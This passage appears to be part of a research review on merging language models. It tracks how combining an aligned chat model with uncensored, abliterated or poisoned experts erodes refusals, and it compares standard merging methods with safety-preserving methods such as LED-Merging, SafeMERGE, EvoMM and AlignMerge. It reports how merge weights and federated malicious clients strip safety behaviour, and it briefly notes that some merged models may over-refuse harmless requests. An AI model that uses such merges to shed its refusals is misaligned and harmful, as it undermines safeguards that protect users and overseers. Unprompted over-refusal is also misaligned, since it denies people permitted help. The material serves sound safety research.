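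The margins may also explain why Josiefied v2 did so much more damage than Orion when merged with Qwen, although it was only slightly more harmful on its own. An expert's own attack success rate measures how often it complies, but not how strongly it prefers to. Suppose a prompt has $a = 3$. An expert with $b = 1$ and an expert with $b = 9$ both comply with it, so a benchmark gives them the same score. But a merge with the first expert starts to comply at a weight of 0.75, and a merge with the second at 0.25. At a weight of 0.6, the first merge refuses and the second complies.

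This remains a hypothesis, because the published results include only the final answers, not the margins. The margins also may not change linearly with the expert's weight, since a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Researchers could easily measure them by comparing the probabilities of a refusing and a complying opening at each expert weight. This would show refusals weakening before any answer changed.

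### More experts, smaller shares

In a plain average of $n$ models, each has a weight of $1/n$, so one unaligned expert among seven has about 14%. Whether this merge is safer than a half-and-half merge depends on the other six models. If all six are aligned, together they have 86% of the weight. If only one is aligned and the other five are domain models without safety training, the aligned model has 14%, the same as the unaligned expert.

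The federated results also suggest that the proportion of malicious clients matters more than their number. Ye and colleagues repeated their attack with 50 and 100 clients, keeping 30% of them malicious. The MD-Judge score fell from 56.0% to 11.4% with 50 clients and from 54.6% to 9.4% with 100. Each malicious client had a smaller share of the data than in the original attack, but together they did as much damage.

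Other merging methods don't automatically shrink each expert's share as more experts are added. In task arithmetic, the unaligned expert keeps the same weight unless the user lowers it. TIES applies the unaligned expert's change to a parameter at full size if it is the only change left after trimming and sign election, however many other experts are in the merge.

A user could try to offset dilution by raising the aligned model's weight, but that has limits. When Hu and colleagues raised the multiplier on an instruction-tuning task vector from 1.1 to 2.0, the model's IFEval score fell from 75.4% to 10.3%. They tested the vector alone, so the usable range may differ when several task vectors are merged.

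## Which standard merging methods resist best?

The published comparisons don't support a general ranking. One favours task arithmetic over TIES, another finds the reverse, and a third finds almost no difference among four methods. The first comes from *LED-Merging*, where Ma, Liu and colleagues ran four standard methods as baselines for their own.

### The baselines in *LED-Merging*

Ma, Liu and colleagues merged a chat model with a mathematics model, a code model or both, using experts built on Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B. For Mistral 7B, they merged only a chat model and a mathematics model. They always used the pre-trained model as the merge base.

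The researchers chose settings for the baselines by grid search, with merging weights from 0.5 to 1.0. For TIES, they tried keeping 50, 70 or 90% of each task vector, far more than the 20% that its inventors recommend. For Model Breadcrumbs, which deletes the largest and smallest changes, they tried dropping the top 1 or 5% and kept 90% of the entries. Model Stock has no settings to tune. The researchers call the chosen settings optimal but don't say how they scored them, which could have been on mathematics, safety or some mixture.

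The two parents that differed most in safety were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Replete-Coder. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 21.50% of HarmBench requests and 18.67% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 61.25% and 90.40% for Replete-Coder. The table shows attack success rates for their merges, where lower is safer.

| Method | HarmBench (%) | Share kept | SORRY-Bench (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
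| Model Stock | 17.25 | 1.11 | 12.67 | 1.08 |
| Task arithmetic | 38.00 | 0.58 | 31.11 | 0.83 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 39.50 | 0.55 | 36.89 | 0.75 |
| TIES | 45.00 | 0.41 | 46.44 | 0.61 |

The methods rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but the amount of safety that survived differs. Task arithmetic kept 58% of the gap on HarmBench and 83% on SORRY-Bench, while TIES kept 41% and 61%. HarmBench scores move in steps of a quarter of a point, which suggests 400 requests. The sampling error would then be about five points either way, too large to distinguish task arithmetic from Breadcrumbs on that benchmark.

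Model Stock appeared to resist best with one expert model, but the result did not hold when the researchers changed the expert. With the original expert, the merge was slightly safer than the chat model, which is surprising because that expert complied with nine in ten SORRY-Bench requests.

### The order changes with the models

The next table gives the results for the other merges. Each cell shows the HarmBench rate, then the SORRY-Bench rate, in per cent. "Broken" marks merges for which Ma, Liu and colleagues withheld safety scores because the model could no longer follow instructions.

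| Models merged | Chat model alone | Other expert alone | Model Stock | Task arithmetic | Breadcrumbs | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chat and maths | 21.50 / 18.67 | 42.00 / 50.60 | 36.00 / 39.55 | 26.50 / 28.89 | 33.00 / 35.78 | 35.75 / 37.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat, maths and code | 21.50 / 18.67 | – | 23.25 / 17.78 | 32.00 / 38.44 | 38.25 / 40.44 | 41.25 / 46.44 |
| Mistral 7B, chat and maths | 54.75 / 53.11 | 46.00 / 69.56 | broken | 55.75 / 69.55 | 63.75 / 70.89 | 62.00 / 79.78 |
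| Llama 2 13B, chat and maths | 28.25 / 32.44 | 45.75 / 56.67 | 20.00 / 24.67 | 31.75 / 34.67 | 47.25 / 38.22 | 39.50 / 40.00 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat and code | 28.25 / 32.44 | 15.50 / 12.44 | broken | 37.00 / 35.56 | 37.75 / 40.44 | 37.00 / 43.56 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat, maths and code | 28.25 / 32.44 | – | broken | 35.00 / 37.78 | 44.75 / 40.44 | 38.25 / 40.22 |

Model Stock fell from first place to last, level with TIES on HarmBench, when the mathematics model MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus replaced Replete-Coder. The mathematics model is the safer of the two experts, yet its Model Stock merge gave harmful answers about twice as often on HarmBench and three times as often on SORRY-Bench as the merge with Replete-Coder. Task arithmetic did best with the mathematics model, keeping 0.76 of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 0.30 for TIES.

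Task arithmetic was safer than TIES in 13 of the 14 comparisons in the two tables and equally safe in the other. Those comparisons overlap considerably, since both benchmarks test the same merges and the three-model merges reuse the experts from the pairs. Still, the pattern covers three model families. TIES's sign election keeps the larger of two conflicting changes in full, which may explain the difference, but Ma, Liu and colleagues did not run TIES without that step, so they can't confirm the cause.

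The Mistral results are hard to use. The chat model was the less safe parent on HarmBench and the safer one on SORRY-Bench, so the share of the gap kept is not meaningful on HarmBench. The TIES merge was worse than both parents, by 7 points on HarmBench and 10 on SORRY-Bench. As with MAmmoTH-2, the releases may also be mismatched, since the appendix lists Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the chat model and Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the merge base.

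In the Llama 2 family, the code model was the safer parent. It gave harmful answers to 15.50% of HarmBench requests, compared with 28.25% for the chat model. All three working merges of the pair gave harmful answers to at least 37% of the requests, about nine points above the worse parent. The code model may have scored low because it was poor at writing harmful instructions, and the chat model may have supplied that ability. This is a guess, because the paper's scores don't separate refusals from weak answers.

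### Low harm from damaged models

The failed Model Stock merges sometimes printed the instruction template that normally precedes a conversation, followed by a confused reply. Ma, Liu and colleagues note that such output can produce a very low attack success rate, so they left those scores out. They were less strict with Breadcrumbs, whose Llama 3 merges with the mathematics model repeated their answers endlessly. For these merges, they withheld the mathematics scores but still published the safety scores.

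Task arithmetic also damaged some merged models. Its three-model Llama 3 merge solved 13.12% of GSM8K problems, while its merge of only the chat and mathematics models solved 54.59%. (The paper's text gives the 13.12% as the two-model result, but its table lists it under the three-model merge.) The three-model merge scored 9.15% on HumanEvalPack, a programming test. TIES scored 30.34% on that test and solved 53.01% of the GSM8K problems.

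The task arithmetic merge lost three quarters of its mathematics score, which makes the safety comparison between it and the TIES merge doubtful. The three-model merge gave harmful answers to 32.00% of HarmBench requests with task arithmetic and 41.25% with TIES. If 22% of the answers from the task arithmetic merge were too garbled to be harmful, and none from the TIES merge were, about 41% of the readable answers from each would be harmful. The researchers did not count garbled answers, but a model that had lost that much mathematical ability could well produce that many.

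The two-model mathematics merge is better evidence for task arithmetic. The two methods scored about the same on GSM8K, at 54.59% and 55.37%, but task arithmetic was nine points safer on HarmBench. Neither merged model would be much use, however, because each scored about 25 points below the original chat and mathematics models, which solved 81.05% and 79.00% of the GSM8K problems.

Checking one skill isn't enough to rule out damage. The Breadcrumbs merge of the Llama 2 chat and mathematics models solved 63.76% of the problems in GSM8K but only 0.36% of those in MATH, a harder set on which the two models scored 7.42% and 14.02% before merging. The Llama 3 programming scores may also be misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored just 1.00% on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, probably because its answers were penalised for their format. If so, a merged model could gain 40 points just by formatting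 its answers differently.

#### Why Model Stock is so erratic

Model Stock's formula suggests a reason for both its best scores and its failures. The method takes the average of the experts and then moves it back towards the pre-trained model, by an amount that depends on the angle between their task vectors. If $c$ is the cosine of that angle for two experts, the merge is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad t = \frac{2c}{1+c}$$

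Model Stock keeps two thirds of the experts' average change when the cosine is 0.5, and about a tenth when it is 0.05. Choudhary and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.011 for two Gemma experts. At that value, Model Stock would keep 2% of the change, leaving almost the pre-trained model.

A pre-trained model has not learned to follow instructions, so this would explain why some merges printed their own template. It might also explain some of the low harm scores. The Llama 2 merge of the chat and mathematics models had the lowest harm rate in its row, at 20.00%, but solved only 26.99% of GSM8K problems, about half as many as its weaker parent. Ma, Liu and colleagues did not report the angles or the safety scores of the pre-trained models, either of which would have tested this explanation.

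#### The effect of who ran the comparison

All these baseline scores come from researchers who were proposing a rival method, and who reported that it was safer than every baseline whose safety score they published. They had no obvious reason to favour task arithmetic over TIES, but they had less reason to tune any baseline well, and poor tuning could change the order of the scores as well as their level. Task arithmetic has one setting to search here, while TIES and Breadcrumbs have two or more, so a coarse search is more likely to miss good settings for those two. The few independent comparisons therefore deserve extra weight.

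### When only one task vector goes in

Ma, Shi and colleagues came close to a fair comparison of methods by fixing the merging weights in advance. In their benchmark, they merged an abliterated expert into an aligned model by task arithmetic, linear averaging, TIES and DARE-TIES, each at five weights. The table shows attack success rates on 400 HarmBench requests. The rates for the aligned models alone were 19.5% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 17.0% (Llama-3.1-8B).

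| Aligned model | Method | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Task arithmetic | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| | Linear | 24.2 | 33.3 | 47.5 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| | TIES | 26.5 | 31.5 | 47.2 | 57.3 | 60.8 |
| | DARE-TIES | 25.3 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Task arithmetic | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| | Linear | 17.7 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 37.2 | 55.0 |
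| | TIES | 20.5 | 24.5 | 29.7 | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| | DARE-TIES | 21.2 | 24.2 | 30.2 | 38.8 | 53.2 |

No method is consistently safest. The largest gap between any two methods at the same weight is 3.5 points, which is probably noise, since scores differ by up to 2.6 points even between two methods that should produce the same model: linear averaging and task arithmetic with an aligned merge base and a single task vector.

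The unaligned expert's weight affected harm far more than the merging method did. Raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.6 under task arithmetic added 19 harmful answers per hundred requests on Qwen and 12 or 13 on Llama. Harm rose at every step with every method. On Qwen it rose fastest between 0.4 and 0.8, and on Llama in the last step, which added 13 to 18 points. These rows also vary the unaligned expert's weight for TIES and DARE-TIES, so the earlier statement that no such results had turned up was wrong.

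At a weight of 1.0, models merged with TIES and DARE-TIES were as harmful as the abliterated expert. At the settings used here, neither trimming small parameter changes, as TIES does, nor deleting random ones, as DARE does, restored the refusals.

This is a fair test of adding one expert to an aligned model, but it doesn't test the main difference between the methods, because TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve when there is only one task vector. The two-model merges by Hammoud and colleagues have the same limitation. TIES and DARE-TIES were almost equally safe there too, while SLERP was the safest of the three grid-search methods for one pair of models and the least safe for the other.

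### Five experts, counted by refusals

In their study of training duration, Kozodoi and colleagues, who had no merging method of their own to promote, found the opposite order to *LED-Merging*. They merged five experts at each combination of three model sizes and eight training durations. TIES merges refused more HarmBench requests than task arithmetic merges in 21 of the 24 combinations, and DARE-TIES merges did so in all 24. For the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters), merges of experts at their best stopping point refused 20.0% of requests with TIES, 19.0% with DARE-TIES, 9.0% with task arithmetic and 7.0% with simple averaging.

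Neither TIES nor DARE-TIES consistently produced more refusals. DARE-TIES merges refused more often at six of eight durations for the 2B model, while TIES merges refused at least as often at every duration for the 4B model. The refusal rates move in steps of half a percentage point, which is consistent with a test set of 200 requests, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

The study also included Greedy Soup, which adds experts one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the merge's score on held-out data. At the best stopping point, its merges refused 6.0, 12.5 and 23.0% of requests at the three model sizes, about as few as with simple averaging. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that the selection score measures accuracy, so the method may reject the safety expert. The resulting merge could then contain no safety training.

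One possible reason TIES did better than task arithmetic in Kozodoi's merges but worse in *LED-Merging* is that the safety expert was merged with different kinds of experts. TIES protects the safety expert's changes from dilution by experts that barely touched the same parameters, but not from larger changes in the opposite direction. The four other experts in Kozodoi's merges had learned unrelated skills, whereas Replete-Coder, in *LED-Merging*, had learned to answer almost anything. Both results could therefore be right.

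The difference in scoring could also explain the reversal. Garbled answers improve a merge's score in *LED-Merging* but worsen it in the Qwen study, which counted refusals. If task arithmetic tends to damage merges of several experts, as the 13.12% on GSM8K suggests, it would look safer than it is in *LED-Merging* and less safe than it is in the Qwen study. Kozodoi and colleagues found that models merged with task arithmetic got worse at mathematics as the experts trained for longer.

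### DARE and newer methods

*LED-Merging* has no baseline for DARE, but *SafeMERGE* (2025) tested plain linear merging with and without it. The tests used a safety method that merges only selected layers, on Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned for school mathematics or medical questions. Results with and without DARE were similar, as expected, because DARE preserves the average change. TIES improved safety for Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, but in the other experiments it worsened performance and sometimes increased harmful answers. DARE-TIES was also inconsistent. In the Gemma experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, it went from the most refusals of four methods to the fewest when the refuser had less training data.

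The broadest test of newer methods is *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It compared eight methods on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each time merging five experts, one of them trained for safety. The methods included Consensus TA, which keeps only the changes that matter to at least two experts, and Localize-and-Stitch, which copies a selected region of each expert into the merge. Localize-and-Stitch did best overall, retaining 89.7% of the experts' performance, compared with 87.2% for task arithmetic, 84.8% for TIES and 83.1% for DARE.

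These percentages average safety with mathematics, coding, languages and instruction following, so they don't show how the methods rank on safety. A merge that kept the other four skills in full but only half of the safety expert's performance would score 90%, more than any method achieved. Consensus TA, for example, discards changes to parameters that only the safety expert changed, which could weaken refusals while skills that share parameters do well.

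Even the methods' average scores ranked differently from one model to another. TIES scored lowest on the pre-trained Gemma-2-2B and highest on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. He et al. trained every expert themselves with a standard procedure, so differences in quality between experts from different developers can't explain the reversal. A ranking of methods on one model family, for safety or anything else, would probably not hold for another.

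## Can a merge be designed to keep the aligned expert's refusals?

The standard merging methods don't use any information about refusals. Several newer methods do, either by testing candidate merges on harmful questions or by locating the weights that refusals seem to depend on. Their published results are mostly better than those of the standard methods, but a lower rate of harmful answers doesn't always mean that the merged model kept the aligned expert's refusals.

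### Choosing the merging weights with safety data

Hammoud and colleagues treated refusing as one more skill to preserve, alongside biology or mathematics. They first built two sets of 1,000 questions with answers. The domain expert models generated the domain set. For the safety set, an uncensored model generated harmful questions, every model in the merge answered them, and Llama Guard 2 identified the safe answers. The researchers randomly chose one safe answer per question as the target and dropped any question that no model answered safely.

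The evolutionary search EvoMM then tried different merging weights and densities and scored each candidate merge on both sets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{merge}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}}$$

Each term measures how poorly the merged model predicts the stored answers, token by token, so lower is better. The paper writes both terms with the opposite sign and maximises them. The factor $\alpha$ weights errors on domain questions relative to errors on refusals. The researchers also added the safety set to LM-Cocktail's sample questions.

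The table gives safe-response rates without and with the safety set.

| Experts | Method | Domain data only (%) | Domain and safety data (%) | Share kept with safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | EvoMM, TIES | 61.6 | 78.1 | 0.50 |
| | EvoMM, DARE-TIES | 60.6 | 78.3 | 0.51 |
| | EvoMM, SLERP | 71.9 | 77.6 | 0.48 |
| | LM-Cocktail | 72.5 | 74.4 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | EvoMM, TIES | 79.8 | 96.0 | 0.96 |
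| | EvoMM, DARE-TIES | 80.1 | 96.1 | 0.96 |
| | EvoMM, SLERP | 86.0 | 90.7 | 0.85 |
| | LM-Cocktail | 92.6 | 94.1 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | EvoMM, TIES | 49.1 | 76.6 | 0.44 |
| | EvoMM, DARE-TIES | 48.3 | 81.1 | 0.61 |
| | LM-Cocktail | 62.3 | 65.3 | 0.01 |

Safety data helped in every row, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. For the Llama pair under TIES, adding it raised the rate from 79.8% to 96.0%, but part of that rise only made up for the poor questions the domain experts had written. With real benchmark questions, the search reached 89.7% without safety data and 96.2% with it, so 6.5 points is a fairer estimate of the refusals' contribution. The trio's TIES merge gained 27.5 points over the domain-only search, but only to 76.6%, about the same as the 76.5% from plain grid search. Only the DARE-TIES version of the trio clearly beat grid search, by about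 eight points.

The Mistral pair kept only half of its safety gap, which is surprising because the search could probably have found a much safer merge. A merging weight of zero returns Mistral itself, with 91.5% safe answers and 49.6% accuracy in science and mathematics. The search instead produced a merge with 78.1% safe answers and 54.2% accuracy. Giving up some safety for accuracy may simply have lowered the loss. The loss also measures safety only indirectly, by how well the merge predicts the wording of particular refusals, some of which came from MAmmoTH.

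The balance factor $\alpha$ matters mainly when it is large. On the Llama pair, results changed little up to 0.5, and the researchers chose 0.3, which gave a safe-response rate of 96.0%. At 1.0, that rate fell to 88.9%, and accuracy was no higher (73.4% against 73.6%). Even a search on safety data alone kept competitive accuracy. The number of questions had no consistent effect, with 95.6% safe answers for 200 questions, 93.0% for 500 and 96.0% for 1,000. This variation suggests that two searches can differ by two or three points by chance.

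Each EvoMM merge took about 45 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, and the whole study used 50 A100-days. That is little compute compared with training a model, but far more than an ordinary merge needs. A more serious limitation, which Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge, is that at least one expert must already refuse reliably. The search only recombines existing weights, so using refusals taken from a public dataset would probably not help if all the models comply with harmful requests.

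OpenBioLLM, the least safe expert tested, still gave safe answers to nearly half of the harmful prompts, so the results don't show how well the method works with an expert whose refusals were deliberately removed. The method's inventors also ran the tests themselves, using Llama Guard 2 both to select the refusals and to grade the merges. Grading the merges with a different judge would be a useful check, even without a full replication.

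### Keeping the experts' changes apart

LED-Merging, the method that Ma, Liu and colleagues compared with the standard ones, needs no search over finished merges. It selects some of each expert's weight changes before adding them to the pre-trained model, in three steps:

1. Location. Run questions and answers for each skill through the expert and the pre-trained model, and score every weight in both by $I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,|\theta \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}|$, the weight multiplied by the slope of the error with respect to it. The score estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero.
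2. Election. Keep only the weights that rank in the top share $r_i$ in both models.
3. Disjoint merging. Discard any weight that the election step kept for more than one expert.

With $m_i$ for the resulting list of ones and zeros, the merge is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, m_i \odot \tau_i$$

The merge uses the pre-trained model's weight wherever no expert's change is kept. The researchers tried shares between 0.1 and 0.4 for the safety expert, so at most 40% of the chat model's changes go into the merge.

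The location score doesn't quite measure what this selection requires. Leaving out a change returns the weight to its pre-trained value, not to zero, so the effect on the error depends, to a first approximation, on $\tau_i \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$. A weight of 0.5 that safety training moved by only 0.001 can therefore get a high score even though undoing the move would barely change the error.

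The scores were still very low. The table gives attack success rates (lower is safer) and compares the merges with the specialists on mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEvalPack).

| Models merged | HarmBench (%) | SORRY-Bench (%) | GSM8K, merge / maths expert (%) | HumanEvalPack, merge / code expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chat and maths | 21.00 | 11.33 | 49.89 / 79.00 | – |
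| Llama 3 8B, chat and code | 14.75 | 10.22 | – | 37.80 / 42.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, all three | 20.75 | 10.44 | 52.39 / 79.00 | 36.59 / 42.68 |
| Mistral 7B, chat and maths | 16.00 | 24.22 | 50.34 / 75.36 | – |
| Llama 2 13B, chat and maths | 13.75 | 11.78 | 43.97 / 64.22 | – |
| Llama 2 13B, chat and code | 14.75 | 15.11 | – | 15.85 / 22.56 |
| Llama 2 13B, all three | 4.00 | 17.11 | 46.40 / 64.22 | 17.68 / 22.56 |

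The Llama 3 code merge is the most relevant test here because it includes the uncensored Replete-Coder. LED-Merging kept more than the whole safety gap (1.17 on HarmBench and 1.12 on SORRY-Bench) and most of the programming skill. For this pair, Model Stock, which uses no safety information, came within 2.5 points of LED-Merging on both safety benchmarks. But Model Stock did badly or broke down with several other combinations, while LED-Merging gave low rates of harmful responses with all seven.

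The merges kept much less of the mathematics specialist's ability, reaching 63 to 72% of its GSM8K score. The paper's abstract claims that the method preserves 95% of utility and gives a GSM8K score of 52.39% as its example, but the results section confirms that this is only 66% of the specialist's score.

#### Safer than the safest parent?

All seven merges gave fewer harmful answers than the chat model that supplied their refusals. The difference was negligible for two of the Llama 3 merges on HarmBench but very large for the Mistral merge. Ma, Liu and colleagues interpret this as stronger safety. But each merge contains only part of the chat model's safety training, so it isn't obvious where extra safety would come from.

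The merged model may over-refuse, turning down even harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The paper doesn't test for this. The mathematics and programming scores rule out a model that refuses everything, but a merge could decline every question that mentions a weapon or a drug without lowering its GSM8K score. The overcautious Gemma merges by Choudhary and colleagues show that merged models can have this problem.

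A merge might also fail to write harmful instructions because it has become less capable. Ma, Liu and colleagues warn about this for broken baseline merges, and some of their own results suggest it too. On Mistral, the lowest attack success rate, 7.75%, came when they kept at most a tenth of the chat model's changes, and the GSM8K score dropped to 42.38%. If the chat model's changes were the source of the refusals, keeping fewer of them should not make the merge safer, unless the discarded changes had made it less safe. A merge that keeps so few changes is also closer to the pre-trained model, which is less able to follow instructions of any kind.

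The Llama 2 results are also odd. Adding the mathematics model to the chat and code models lowered harm on HarmBench from 14.75% to 4.00%, even though the mathematics model alone answered 45.75% of the requests. On SORRY-Bench, the same addition raised harm slightly. Counting refusals and garbled answers separately would help explain these results, as would testing the models on harmless questions that sound alarming.

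The election step had a large effect on safety. When it ranked weights only by their importance in the fine-tuned Mistral models, the merged model gave harmful answers on HarmBench 58.00% of the time. Ranking them only by their importance in the pre-trained model reduced this to 35.25%, and using both reduced it to 16.00%. The GSM8K scores were 54.13%, 50.64% and 50.34% respectively, so the improvement in safety came with only a small loss of mathematical skill. This is more encouraging than the comparison without the disjoint step, where safety and mathematical skill moved in opposite directions.

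LED-Merging requires no further training, but it needs example questions and answers for each skill and a pass through every model to compute gradients for all its weights. The user must then choose a share and a merging weight for each expert. As with the safety-data method, these results come from tests run by the inventors, who also tuned the competing methods.

### Repairing a fine-tune layer by layer

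*SafeMERGE* addresses a slightly different situation, in which an aligned model refuses less after somebody fine-tunes it on harmless data. The aligned model is the common ancestor, so the fine-tune has the form $P + A + D$ from the earlier discussion of merge bases. The aim is to fix the parts of $D$ that weakened the refusals.

The developers trained two adapters on each aligned model, one for the task and one for safety. The safety adapter learned from up to 2,500 harmful prompts with safe answers. They then examined the task adapter one layer at a time. For layer $i$, let $V_i$ be the aligned model's weights minus the pre-trained model's, and $\Delta W_i$ the task adapter's change. The test is

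$$\rho_i = \cos\left(\Delta W_i,\ C_i\,\Delta W_i\right), \qquad C_i = \frac{V_i V_i^\top}{\lVert V_i\rVert_F}$$

Multiplying by $C_i$ emphasises the part of the change that lies in the directions alignment training used. If $\rho_i$ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method mixes the layer with the corresponding layer of the safety adapter, typically giving the task adapter a weight of 0.7 or 0.8. It leaves the other layers unchanged. At the best settings, it mixed 28 or 29 of up to 64 layers in the Llama models and 34 of up to 56 in the Qwen models.

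The next table compares three ways of mixing the selected layers. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, followed by task accuracy. PubMedQA tests medical knowledge.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Linear | DARE-linear | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 7.5 / 27.0 | 8.1 / 26.8 | 5.8 / 26.5 |
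| Llama 2 7B, PubMedQA | 5.0 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 72.6 | 8.1 / 72.2 | 7.9 / 72.4 | 4.3 / 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 8.8 / 78.5 | 9.5 / 78.2 | 12.9 / 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PubMedQA | 11.3 / 74.4 | 23.5 / 78.8 | 9.1 / 79.0 | 9.6 / 78.7 | 13.8 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 8.2 / 72.9 | 8.3 / 72.6 | 15.8 / 60.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, PubMedQA | 18.2 / 73.6 | 26.0 / 79.6 | 8.5 / 80.3 | 8.3 / 79.9 | 18.5 / 75.4 |
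| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 10.1 / 78.4 | 10.3 / 78.1 | 15.5 / 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PubMedQA | 14.2 / 73.2 | 20.2 / 78.8 | 11.1 / 79.5 | 11.0 / 79.3 | 14.4 / 75.1 |

Linear mixing removed between about a third and three quarters of the harmful answers and lowered task accuracy by at most half a point. In the seven rows after the first, where TIES did poorly, it left accuracy within 2.4 points of the model before fine-tuning, and harm was usually close to that model's level too. TIES may have undone most of the fine-tuning, including the useful part. That explanation fits the numbers and is simpler than the developers' suspicion that TIES reinforces harmful directions.

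The linear merges of Llama 3.1 and both Qwen models were safer than the original chat models. This is easier to explain than the same result for LED-Merging, because the safety adapters added safety training beyond what the chat models already had. The Llama 3.1 model with its safety adapter gave 6.3% harmful answers, and the rates for its merges fell between that and the fine-tuned model's rate. The published benchmarks again include no test for over-refusal, although scores for following formatting instructions and for general knowledge barely changed.

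One experiment supports choosing layers by the direction of their change rather than its size. When the developers picked layers by how far they had moved, Llama 3.1 gave 17.4% harmful answers after fine-tuning on GSM8K, compared with 8.8% under the cosine test. With that method, its accuracy also fell to 42.1%, far below the 73.8% it scored before fine-tuning. Losing the mathematics adapter therefore can't be the only thing that went wrong, and the comparison may exaggerate the cosine test's advantage.

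#### Would it work on an uncensored expert?

The experiments provide little evidence on this, because the fine-tuned models were only mildly unaligned. The worst gave harmful answers to 28.3% of the requests. The developers had much worse models available, because they had trained adapters on harmful material to build a competing defence that subtracts harmful changes. When trained on one of the two datasets, the Llama versions gave harmful answers to at least 94% of DirectHarm requests. The developers used these adapters for the subtraction but studied SafeMERGE only with harmless fine-tuning.

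Reversing the sign of $\Delta W_i$ also reverses $C_i\,\Delta W_i$, so the cosine between them stays the same. A change that undoes alignment training therefore gets the same score as one that reinforces it. The test can detect changes unrelated to the safety direction but not changes opposed to it, although the developers describe a low score as a sign of either.

This may not matter much for harmless fine-tuning, where the damage is a side effect. It could matter a great deal for an abliterated model, and it could also matter for a domain model built directly on the pre-trained network, such as OpenBioLLM. Measured from the aligned model, the domain model's changes are $E - A$, and $V$ is $A$. The $-A$ term, which removes the alignment, therefore lies along the directions that the test treats as safe. Scoring the layers of an abliterated model would check this concern and take only a few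 matrix multiplications.

Merging takes little computation and can be done without a GPU. The computation grows in proportion to the size of the adapters. Training the safety adapter takes more computation, but a developer can reuse the adapter for every later fine-tune of the same model.

### Penalising movement in safety-relevant directions

The layer test makes a separate decision for each layer. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, the AlignMerge paper that misdescribed the 2024 results, instead put safety into a single objective for the whole merge. Let $\delta$ be the merged model's distance from an instruction-tuned model, written as a vector, and $\Delta_k$ the same for expert $k$. AlignMerge looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

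$$\sum_k \lambda_k \lVert \delta - \Delta_k\rVert_G^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{align}} \lVert P_A\,\delta\rVert_{F_A}^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{bud}}\left[\max(0,\ \mathcal{A}_{\min} - \mathcal{A})\right]^2$$

The first term keeps the merge near the experts. $G$ is a Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predictions change as the weights move in each direction. Minimising this term alone gives an ordinary weighted average of the experts. The second term penalises movement in the directions $P_A$ that most affect the model's predictions on safety examples, as measured by a second Fisher matrix, $F_A$. The third term adds a penalty if an alignment score $\mathcal{A}$ drops below a chosen minimum.

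A single direction shows how the first two terms interact. If the experts' average change is $d$, the general sensitivity is $g$ and the safety sensitivity is $f$, the best movement is

$$\delta = \frac{g}{g + \lambda_{\text{align}}\,f}\;d$$

With $g = 1$, $f = 4$ and $\lambda_{\text{align}} = 1$, the merge moves a fifth of the way. In a direction that doesn't affect safety, $f = 0$ and the merge moves the whole way.

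The penalty applies equally to movement towards more refusals and movement towards fewer, so it would also resist improvements from the safety-trained model included in each merge. Distance alone is a poor measure of whether a model has become safer. In the paper's measurements, the safety-trained Llama 3 lies 0.18 from the instruction-tuned one in the safety-relevant directions, and a domain expert lies 0.24 from the instruction-tuned one.

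The main results for Llama 3 8B are below. AQI, the Alignment Quality Index, is the score that AlignMerge uses for $\mathcal{A}$. Higher is better for AQI and the judge model's rating, and lower is better for toxic outputs. The last column compares usefulness with Expert 1's.

| Model or merge | AQI | Toxic outputs (%) | Judge's rating | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.62 | 18.4 | 7.4 | −4.1 |
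| Safety-trained model | 0.78 | 6.1 | 8.3 | −7.3 |
| Expert 1 | 0.55 | 25.8 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 0.57 | 24.1 | 7.1 | +0.6 |
| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3 | 8.4 | −0.1 |
| AlignMerge without the direction penalty | 0.70 | 14.7 | 7.7 | −0.2 |
| AlignMerge without the minimum score | 0.71 | 13.9 | 7.8 | −0.4 |

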